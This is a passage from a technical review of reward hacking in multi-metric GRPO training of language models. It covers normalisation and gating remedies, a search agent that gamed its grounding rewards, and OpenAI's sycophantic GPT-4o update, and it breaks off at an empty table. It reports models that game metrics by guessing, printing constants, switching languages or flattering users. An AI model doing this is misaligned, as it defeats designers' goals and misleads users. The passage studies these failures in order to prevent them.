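If two uncorrelated metrics have standard deviations of 1 and 5, C is zero and σ_total is √(1 + 25), or about 5.10. The first metric's correlation with the advantage is then 1 / 5.10 = 0.20, and the second's is 5 / 5.10 = 0.98. The second metric therefore accounts for 0.98², or 96%, of the variation in the advantages. If the algorithm instead normalises each metric to a standard deviation of 1 before adding them, the sum has a standard deviation of √2, and both correlations are 1 / √2 = 0.71.

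In this example, GRPO merely neglects the first metric. In the translation experiment accuracy fell, and the theorem can account for that too if the metrics conflict:

| Correlation between the metrics | Sum first: narrow metric | Sum first: wide metric | Normalise first: both metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

When the correlation is −0.5, outputs that score well on the narrow metric tend to get low advantages, so GRPO trains the model to do worse on it. For two metrics, this happens whenever their correlation is below the negative of the smaller spread divided by the larger.

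The real metrics could easily meet this condition. In the untrained Llama's translations of news, the standard deviation was 0.064 for accuracy and 0.205 for readability, so a correlation below about −0.31 would be enough. In its Chinese translations of literary texts, readability varied about 14 times as much as accuracy, so a correlation below −0.07 would be enough. These figures are only a rough guide because they are based on the spread across different texts, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same text. But Ichihara and colleagues also recorded a negative correlation between the two Japanese metrics during training.

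The same theorem holds for Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. Yet Dr. GRPO raised Llama's Japanese readability only to 0.77, while in Chinese it led to slightly more gaming of readability than GRPO did. A likely reason is that both methods penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. The Japanese scores vary so little that leaving out the division makes the advantages several times smaller, and the penalty then keeps the model closer to that starting point. The Chinese readability scores have a standard deviation of about 1 or more, so leaving out the division does not weaken the advantages this way.

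### Normalising each metric first

MO-GRPO, the method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, calculates an advantage for each metric and adds the results:

advantage = sum over metrics of (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

With MO-GRPO, designers no longer have to put the metrics on a common scale, because multiplying all the readability scores by 100 would leave the advantages unchanged. But MO-GRPO does not necessarily favour the better output. If a group consisted only of the English reply and the Japanese translation above, the English reply would get +1 for readability and −1 for accuracy, and the translation would get the reverse, so both totals would be zero. GRPO would give the English reply +1 and the translation −1. MO-GRPO therefore removes the incentive to write English without creating one to write Japanese.

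Over many groups, this was enough. For all five combinations of model and language, MO-GRPO kept accuracy at least as high as before training and achieved a higher win rate than GRPO:

| Model and language | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, MO-GRPO | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Sarashina, Japanese | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66.0% | 76.8% |
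| Qwen, Japanese | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 33.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 53.9% | 68.1% |

The judge rated translations as worse after GRPO only in the two Llama rows. With Sarashina, GRPO lowered accuracy but still beat the untrained model 66% of the time, so the gain in readability may have been worth the loss in accuracy.

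The highest win rate, 88.8% for Qwen's Japanese translations after MO-GRPO training, is also the hardest to explain. Training left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67. Either the translations improved in a way that neither metric measures, or the judge was responding to something other than quality. Human readers could settle this, but the researchers used only automatic evaluation, which they list as a limitation.

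Normalisation can also balance two metrics so evenly that the model learns little. In a test on general instructions, one metric was a preference model that favours long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised the first and lowered the second, while MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both metrics matter, but the model would have scored about the same without the training.

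Results with larger models were mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO improved Japanese readability without lowering accuracy. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.89 for readability and 0.59 for accuracy, almost the same as the smaller Llama after it had learned to write English, so the larger model may often have replied in English from the start. MO-GRPO raised its accuracy to 0.62 and left readability at 0.89, so it may still have been replying in English after training.

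A metric's spread is a poor guide to how much weight it should get. In a simulation with 50 possible actions, Ichihara and colleagues added random noise to three rewards, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO largely followed the noisiest reward, while MO-GRPO found better actions sooner. But a small spread can be mostly noise, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by such a spread makes GRPO's updates noisier. Normalising each metric separately exposes every metric to this problem.

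One alternative is to measure each metric's mean and spread once, on a sample of texts, and use those fixed values throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues tried this and saw no reward hacking, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. Having a sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than how it is obtained. Fixed values would not magnify tiny differences, but they may not suit every kind of text. For example, Llama's readability score averaged 0.74 on social media posts and 0.43 on news.

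### A penalty for the wrong language

In the Chinese experiment, Llama also learned to avoid the language it was supposed to write. The researchers compared MO-GRPO with a direct patch, in which a language detector checked each translation and any that was not in Chinese got a very bad readability score. The table shows the share of test translations that were not in Chinese:

| Training method | No penalty | With penalty |
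|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

The untrained model's figure was 14.7%. The penalty was better than normalisation at stopping this fault. Using both halved the remaining cases, but that is a difference of about five sentences out of 851. GRPO with the penalty and MO-GRPO without it had almost identical win rates, at 71.5% and 71.7%, while MO-GRPO with the penalty reached 74.0%.

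The remedies may help each other, because the penalty widens the spread of the readability metric. TRank, the Chinese metric, gives easier texts lower scores, averaging about −2.4 for the untrained model, and the penalty sets the score to 10. If one of eight translations is in English, its score raises the group's standard deviation to about 4. GRPO then shrinks every other difference in the group, including differences in accuracy. MO-GRPO normalises accuracy separately, so the penalty cannot affect the accuracy signal.

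To write such a penalty, designers must know what the model will do wrong and have a reliable way to detect it. Here they could add it after seeing the non-Chinese output, and language detectors already existed. It would do nothing about a model that writes Chinese but drops half the sentence. (A monitor that looks for gaming in general could trigger penalties for faults nobody has listed, but the model may learn to fool it.)

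MO-GRPO requires no such foresight, but it needs a separate score for each metric. A team's composite reward often includes these scores, but a coach that weighs several metrics and returns only one mark out of ten does not provide them, so MO-GRPO cannot normalise each metric separately. The method also gives the metrics equal weight. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this could be wrong for safety and style, or when one metric is less reliable than another, and suggest adding weights. They did not test MO-GRPO on a real task with more than two metrics.

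When two normalised metrics have equal weights, neither can have a negative correlation with the advantage. Adding a third metric with the same weight makes a negative correlation possible. For example, if accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with both brevity and tidy formatting, and those two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, accuracy's correlation with the advantage is about −0.16, so training pushes accuracy down.

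Normalisation also does not repair a faulty metric. If a model can easily raise its accuracy score without translating more accurately, giving that score more influence increases the reward for doing so. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents various errors in MetricX, another automatic measure of translation quality, and reports that these errors lead to reward hacking when researchers train translation models on it.

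### The same idea at NVIDIA

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each metric separately, but does so to distinguish outputs that GRPO treats alike. If a model produces two outputs and one fails both of two metrics, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one metric or both. GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both as for passing one. The method then divides the advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding metrics does not make the updates larger.

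The NVIDIA researchers trained single models to call software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for using the required format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When the researchers instead removed the division step from GRPO, correct formatting fell to 0%.

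The mathematics training rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO. Two other models were also more accurate after GDPO than after GRPO, but less accurate than before training. Some loss of accuracy is understandable when a model has to write much shorter answers.

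Both rewards were either 0 or 1, so a difference in units cannot explain the loss. Brevity is easier to achieve than correctness, and Li and colleagues found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that MO-GRPO also fails in this situation. Halving the weight on length made little difference. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's score on AIME rose to 57.7%, but the share of long answers also rose, to 12.3%.

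Separate normalisation can give an easy metric more influence once the model almost always meets it. Suppose a model gives 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 are short enough, and the one long answer is correct. The long answer gets +1 for correctness but −3.87 for length, because long answers are rare, for a total of −2.87. A short wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and +0.26 for length, for a total of −0.74. Training therefore discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as each short wrong one. GRPO would treat the two kinds of answer alike, since each earns one point in total. This may partly explain why GDPO nearly eliminated long answers.

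### Later tests and revisions

Several groups have since compared GDPO with GRPO on single models, and they disagree about how well it works. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, tested it on mathematics and tool use, and Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, on programming with seven rewards. Yuan and colleagues included it in their experiments with accuracy, format and length. These are the average accuracies on each set of benchmarks:

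| Test | Before training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (Yuan and colleagues) | 55.9% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base (Jiang and colleagues) | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base (Jiang and colleagues) | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B (Jiang and colleagues) | 47.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (Hu and colleagues) | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% |

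In the first test, GDPO recovered most of the accuracy that GRPO had lost. In the next two, it kept 97.8% and 99.99% of answers within the length limit, but accuracy collapsed. Jiang and colleagues also tried separate normalisation without GDPO's final step over the batch, and the smaller model reached 38.8% accuracy. This is odd because the advantages in each group already average zero, so the final step only multiplies them all by a common factor and cannot shift the balance between accuracy and length. Larger updates may have made training unstable. For the 7-billion-parameter model on tool use, the same step helped, raising accuracy from 44.3% to 60.1%. Repeated runs would show whether either result is typical.

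Jiang and colleagues propose DVAO, which multiplies each normalised metric by its own standard deviation. They reason that the model can learn more from a metric with a large spread. But this cancels the normalisation, so the advantages within a group are proportional to those GRPO would calculate from the summed reward. CorrGRPO also keeps the summed reward and changes only the number that GRPO divides it by. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards has 91% of the total variance. Their formula makes every advantage about 1.7 times larger and leaves that reward just as dominant.

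DVAO and CorrGRPO nevertheless beat GDPO in their developers' tests. DVAO reached 42.2% and 47.5% in mathematics, and CorrGRPO averaged 51.5% in programming with the largest model. These results suggest that mismatched reward scales were not the main problem in those tests. In the programming test, all the rewards had a maximum of 1 before weighting, and the researchers had chosen the weights themselves. Neither method would be safe for the Japanese translations, because readability would dominate again.

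Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, keep the separate normalisation but reduce the weight of nearly mastered metrics. They multiply each metric's weight by the fraction of its range that lies between its current average and its maximum. An exponent controls the strength of the adjustment. In the example with 16 answers, correctness averages 0.5 and length about 0.94, so their weights become 0.5 and 0.06. The long correct answer now gets +0.26 and each short wrong one −0.48. In mathematics, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5% on AIME problems.

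The method requires each metric's minimum and maximum, and it treats any distance from the maximum as room for improvement. That would be a mistake for readability in news translation if accurate translations cannot score much above Llama's average of 0.43, because readability would keep more than half its weight however well the model translates.

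## Correctness against brevity, speed and other easy metrics

Normalisation can correct for two metrics having different spreads, but not for one being easier to satisfy than the other. In the mathematics training by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, one model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues explain why this happens and compare several remedies. All their experiments also train single models.

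### Why training settles on the easy metric

The analysis assumes that a model can respond to a problem by guessing, solving it or doing nothing. Guessing produces a short answer, so it always earns the brevity reward. Solving takes longer and gives a correct answer with probability ρ. Doing nothing earns neither the brevity reward nor the correctness reward. Some problems have short correct solutions, so guessing and solving can each earn both rewards, with probability η.

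Suppose that no answer can be both short and correct (η = 0) and that solving works 90% of the time. If the training reward is the average of the two metrics, guessing always earns 0.50, while solving earns 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 on average. Guessing wins because brevity is certain and correctness is not. In general, its lead is:

lead = (1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × reward for satisfying one metric alone

The lead disappears only if solving never fails or every answer satisfies both metrics.

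Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then push the probability of guessing towards 100%, regardless of how the model started. The proof covers every rule that treats the two metrics alike, gives some reward for satisfying one of them, and never gives less for satisfying both. In one simulation, the model began by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Solving became more common at first, but guessing later took over. If the designer's true objective weighted correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the model's score would have risen and then fallen to 0.19, while a model that always solved would have scored 0.83.

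The theorem describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely. The takeover can be very slow when the lead is small. One of the simulations needed a million updates, and a real run may stop long before that.

Whether guessing is a failure also depends on what the designers want. If their objective is a weighted sum of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and no answer can satisfy both, guessing is the better choice on any problem that the model solves less than one time in nine. Few designers would agree with that. They want short answers, but only if they are correct, and a weighted sum cannot express that condition.

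### Why a small weight may not help

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, solving in the example above earns 0.81 on average and guessing only 0.10, which seems to settle the matter. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weights. Here are the advantages in two groups of eight answers:

| Group | Correct and long | Wrong and short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, three wrong and short, four wrong and long | +2.61 | −0.17 | −0.52 |
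| None correct, three short, five long | (none) | +1.29 | −0.77 |

In the group with a correct answer, the weights work as intended, and training discourages short wrong answers. In the group with no correct answer, rewards of 0.1 and 0 normalise to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so training reinforces short wrong answers at full strength, no matter how small the weight on brevity is.

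This happens more often on harder problems. If a model solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, 43% do.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the weight on brevity could be, as a fraction of the weight on correctness, before training switched from solving to guessing. They assumed that no answer could satisfy both metrics:

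| Chance that solving works | GRPO, model mostly solves at first | GRPO, model mostly guesses at first | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | any weight below 1 | any weight below 1 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.21 | none | 0.3 |

GRPO works with almost any weight on easy problems, but on hard ones it can fail even at 0.001, the smallest weight Li and colleagues tried. A training set usually contains both, so no single weight is safe for all of it. Without the division, a small enough weight works for any problem that the model sometimes solves. But in their experiments on language models, Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, only with equal weights, so whether it would work with a small weight in practice remains open.

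*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) makes a related argument about rewards that fall gradually as an answer gets longer. It mistakenly concludes that, for two wrong answers, the advantage grows without limit as their lengths converge. The advantages stay at +1 and −1 because the difference in reward and the standard deviation shrink together. Even so, a difference of a single token is enough for GRPO to reinforce the shorter wrong answer at full strength.

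### Brevity in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. Answers could be at most 512 tokens long, and those under 200 tokens earned the brevity reward. The main measure, pass@4, is the share of about 1,500 test problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts:

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
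|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Every method that rewarded brevity, except gating, produced a model that wrote only a guess. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, behaved similarly when asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. It worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens when trained on correctness alone, but wrote "Answer" and the number 1 when trained on the summed rewards.

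The guessing models still did better than the untrained one, whose answers averaged 497 tokens. Many of those answers probably hit the 512-token limit before reaching a result, which made correct answers rare at the start of training, when small weights fail. The damage may be milder in more realistic settings. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity reward for answers under 512. Its single-attempt accuracy was 57.9% with the sum, 66.3% with gating and 70.8% with correctness alone.

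The methods did not all fail for the same reason. This becomes clear if the model trained with gating is scored by the rewards that produced the guessing models:

| Reward | Score of the model trained on it | Score of the gated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of correctness and brevity | 0.604 | 0.572 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.465 |
| Minimum | 0.205 | 0.332 |

With equal weights, the guessing model has a higher proxy reward but lower accuracy than the gated model, which is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it. With the other two rewards, the guessing model scores lower than the gated model on its own training reward. These rewards rank the two models correctly, but GRPO did not reach the better one.

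A likely reason is that guessing is hard to unlearn. Once all the answers in a group are short, they get the same brevity reward, so it no longer affects the advantages. Only correctness then distinguishes the answers, but the model has stopped writing out solutions, so training can only reinforce lucky guesses. Another weakness of the minimum is that it gives no reward for a long correct answer, so the model gets no credit for learning to solve a problem before learning to be brief.

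The Lagrangian constraint raises the weight on brevity while fewer than half the answers are short, and lowers it once more than half are. The weight started at 0.5 and fell to zero within about 20 steps of the model meeting the target. The model kept guessing even though training then continued on correctness alone. Moonshot's annealed bonuses for parallel work carry the same risk, because the behaviour they taught may persist after they are removed.

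A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help either. The model still guessed when the penalty was weak, and a penalty 100 times stronger held its accuracy to 5.4%, up from 4.9% before training.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

The gated reward multiplies the two metrics instead of adding them:

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

Correctness and brevity are each 0 or 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, the value in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. If a group contains no correct answer, all its rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from it. A weighted sum would instead teach the model to guess. Li and colleagues prove that in their three-action model, GRPO with gating learns to solve from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as solving sometimes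 works.

The size of the bonus had little effect on accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ rose from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for training on correctness alone.

With gating, Qwen3-4B's answers became 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone, but pass@4 fell by about 5 percentage points. With λ = 1, 55% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short, and 70% of those were wrong. The short wrong answers received no reward, but training on short correct answers evidently made the model briefer in general, including on problems it couldn't solve.

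The NVIDIA experiments are a useful check because their length limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room for real solutions. Gating raised GDPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 68.9% to 70.3% but left GRPO's at 68.3%. It also reduced the pressure to be brief, and the share of GRPO's answers to AIME problems that exceeded the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. So gating does not always improve accuracy, and it may help less when the ungated reward does less damage.

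Gating made the effect of the weights more predictable. Each reduction in the weight on length led to more long answers, whereas without gating the weight had to fall to 0.25 before long answers clearly became more common. Liu and colleagues' version also works for metrics that are not simply right or wrong, because designers can set a minimum primary score that an output must reach before it earns any auxiliary reward.

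Even with gating, GRPO can discourage a correct answer for being long. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and short, one is correct and long, and one is wrong. With λ = 1, their respective rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The long correct answer falls below the group's mean of about 0.81 and gets an advantage of −0.90. This penalty may be acceptable on an easy problem, but on a hard one the model could learn to abandon reasoning it needs.

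*SmartThinker* (2026) addresses this by recalculating the weight on length during training. Wrong answers get no length reward or penalty, and correct answers lose points for being too long. To keep every correct answer's advantage at zero or above, the weight must satisfy:

weight ≤ share of wrong answers / (mean length reward − lowest length reward)

If the long answer in the example has a length reward of −1 and the others 0, the limit is 0.125 / (−0.125 + 1), or about 0.14. At that weight, the long correct answer has an advantage of zero. If every answer in a group is correct, the limit is zero, although this is when shortening them would be safest.

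*Think Right* (2025) uses a simpler combination for single reasoning models. It gives correctness the largest reward, rewards brevity only when the final answer is correct, and adjusts the length reward to the task's difficulty.

### Programs that run fast

In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues trained models to write programs. The primary reward required a program to pass every test. The auxiliary reward in one setting went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. In another, it went to programs that finished in under 3 milliseconds, which none of the correct programs did. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 185 new problems:

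| Training reward | pass@4, 60 ms reward | Average running time, 60 ms reward | Correct and faster than the reference | pass@4, 3 ms reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.459 | 383 ms | 11.3% | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 16.4% | 0.593 |
| Sum | 0.350 | 63 ms | 20.1% | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.372 | 49 ms | 20.8% | 0.123 |
| Gating | 0.595 | 434 ms | 21.5% | 0.585 |

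Here, training with the sum or MO-GRPO made the model worse, so the failure is clearer than in the brevity experiment. After training on the sum, Qwen3-1.7B answered one problem by printing a constant without reading the input. With gating, the same model found a better algorithm for that problem, replacing a slow nested calculation with running totals.

The gain in speed was modest, however. Gating cut the average running time by 11% compared with correctness alone, and it produced almost the same share of fast, correct programs as MO-GRPO (21.5% against 20.8%). Its main advantage over MO-GRPO was that it kept the correct programs that were slow, so a designer with no use for slow programs would see much less difference between the two.

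Li and colleagues didn't test weights, the minimum or a constraint on programs, so the full comparison of methods comes from mathematics.

### Where weights and constraints held up

One mathematics experiment rewarded negative final answers. About 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so the reward imitates a flaw in a grader and conflicts with correctness almost everywhere. The weighted sum worked for the larger of two models:

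| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@4 | Qwen3-4B, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Gating | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The weights may have worked for the larger model because it learns to solve more of the problems, so fewer of its groups lack a correct answer. For the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried five weights on the auxiliary reward, from 0.1 to 0.5. The lower weights delayed the collapse, but in all five runs the model ended up giving a negative answer nearly every time.

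But model size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same weights failed for Qwen3-4B when the auxiliary reward was for brevity. A bare guess is right about 20% of the time and then earns both rewards, whereas a model that always gives a negative answer is right only about 3% of the time. The correctness reward therefore does less to discourage the brevity shortcut.

The minimum did the opposite of the weighted sum, holding up fairly well for the smaller model and collapsing for the larger. Designers could not have predicted either model's result from a trial on the other. A short trial could also mislead them. For most of its run, Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on the sum with the reward for negative answers was about as accurate as the model trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy then collapsed to 4.4%.

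Constraints did better with Llama models and a brevity limit of 128 tokens. The Lagrangian method kept accuracy above 60% for both the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, and gating reached 65.7% and 62.7%, respectively. Gating shortened answers without a collapse in accuracy, but accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points below the 76.6% that both models reached when trained on correctness alone.

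### Choosing the primary reward

Gating requires designers to choose a primary reward. Li and colleagues propose using short trial runs to make that choice. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has drifted, and make the reward with the least drift the primary one. They then discard the copies and start the real training.

The method relies on shortcuts looking unlike anything the original model would write. It generates answers with the trained copy and calculates how much less probable they are under the original model, averaged over tokens. For Qwen3-4B, this drift was 4.18 after training on brevity and 1.01 after training on correctness. The method chose correctness in every experiment. Measuring drift on the original model's answers instead would have led to choosing brevity here, because those answers do not contain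 the new shortcut.

Most designers already know that correctness matters more than brevity. The method would be more useful where the order is unclear, but Li and colleagues didn't test it there. The method could also pick a useless reward. If the original model already earns a reward on every attempt, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so the copy doesn't drift and the method makes that reward the primary one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee that a reward matches what the designers want.

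Gating makes the primary reward more important, because a model that can fool the correctness check earns both the primary reward and the bonuses. In these experiments the check was sound, and the researchers had constructed the auxiliary rewards themselves. Gating also assumes a single primary reward, so it does not settle what to do when two goals matter equally.

Li and colleagues did not test teams, so their results may not carry over to them. In the earlier example, the researcher and editor solve 70% of the questions when both work and 60% when the editor idles. Suppose that when the team is correct, each agent gets 0.5, plus another 0.5 if its own message is short, and that the editor's message is short only when it idles. The editor then averages 0.35 by working and 0.60 by idling. Gating the bonus on correctness prevents the editor from getting it when the team fails, but still rewards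 the editor for contributing nothing when the researcher succeeds alone. Designers would have to gate the bonus on the agent's own contribution, which brings back the problem of credit assignment.

### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run with more rewards and a less artificial purpose. Verma trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Rewarding only correct answers had not taught it to search well, so Verma combined five metrics:

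reward = F1 + grounding − search cost − repeated searches − invalid tool calls

Each of the last four terms also had its own weight. F1 here measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the documents the agent retrieved. An agent could score well on every term except F1 without answering correctly.

The training reward rose while accuracy fell. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed, with answers so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the cause.

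The log records only about one search per question at step 1,000, which seems to contradict Verma's claim that the agent learned to search a lot because this looked diligent. The agent may instead have learned to search once and build its answer from words in the results. That would raise the grounding score and avoid the penalties for cost and repetition, even if the answer was wrong.

The repair multiplies the other four terms by a gate that opens as F1 rises:

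reward = F1 + gate × (grounding − penalties), where gate = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1, so a wrong answer earns nothing for grounding and a partly correct one earns a little. Verma prefers this to an all-or-nothing gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That is no advantage with GRPO, which doesn't differentiate the reward, but partial credit does help it distinguish between two imperfect answers.

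The gate also covers the penalties, so an agent that gets a question completely wrong is not penalized for needless searches or invalid tool calls. Leaving the penalties outside the gate would fix this, but the agent could then avoid them on hard questions by not searching at all.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped once the gate was in place, but a later comparison is less clear-cut. When Verma removed the gate but kept other changes that stabilise training, the agent's performance declined without collapsing, whereas an agent rewarded for F1 alone collapsed at about step 600. The gate therefore seems to improve what the agent learns, while other parts of the method help prevent collapse.

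The size of the improvement is also unknown. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them. The ungated agent's accuracy at step 500, 26.8%, falls between the two.

Verma also tried normalising the five metrics separately, but none of the four versions beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correlations between the metrics, which make their separate updates partly cancel out. For example, a thorough search improves grounding but costs more. However, one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are not a reliable test of separate normalisation.

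If an agent almost never answers correctly, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing from the auxiliary rewards. The method of Li and colleagues has the same limitation. For such agents, Verma recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

### New reward signals in ChatGPT

The same kind of problem may have affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to how the company combined its reward signals.

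The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

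Changes that are harmless one at a time can together reward flattery. In a hypothetical case, the primary reward takes 0.30 points off a flattering reply, and each of three changes adds 0.12. With one change, the reply still has a net penalty of 0.18 points, and with two the penalty is 0.06. With all three, the reply earns a net 0.06 points, so training begins to encourage flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

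OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but the tests had a similar gap. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward used, so they were a poor check on whether the reward had gone wrong.

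OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The explanation omits the weights of the reward signals and any results from training without the user ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. It fits the pattern in the experiments above but is much weaker evidence for that pattern than the experiments are.

Gating would also be harder to apply here, because a good conversation can't be checked as simply as a mathematics answer. OpenAI could count user ratings only for replies that reach a minimum primary score, but a reply that is accurate, helpful and flattering would pass the gate and then get higher ratings than a plainer one.

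OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days after the release and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

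## Subtracting points for detected gaming

Unlike gating, which withholds a bonus until an output qualifies for it, a penalty subtracts points, so it needs a detector that can recognise gaming. Detection was easy for the Chinese translations because language detectors already existed. The detectors in this section make more mistakes, so the size and form of the penalty matter more. All the experiments train single models, and most target exploits such as rewriting a test, where the model fakes a metric instead of raising it at the expense of another.

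### Medical answers without the reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions from US medical exams. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another. A model rewarded for correct answers can skip the reasoning and state the answer at once, or write its reasoning outside the marked section. Tarek and Beheshti subtract points for both:

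reward = 1.0 × answer score − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer score is 1 for a right answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A program detects early answers by measuring how similar the reasoning section is to a list of phrases such as "the answer is definitely". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the similarity value is used as the penalty. A second detector counts the words before the reasoning section and applies a fixed penalty if there are too many.

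These penalties may be too small. An early correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 still scores 0.6 if it earns the full point for correctness, while an honest wrong answer scores 0. A model that guesses better than it reasons could therefore still score higher by guessing.

The models trained on 1,000 questions. Tarek and Beheshti tested them on 200 more from the same exams and 200 from a broader set of health questions, and compared them with models fine-tuned without the penalties:

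| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Gaming without penalties | Gaming with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
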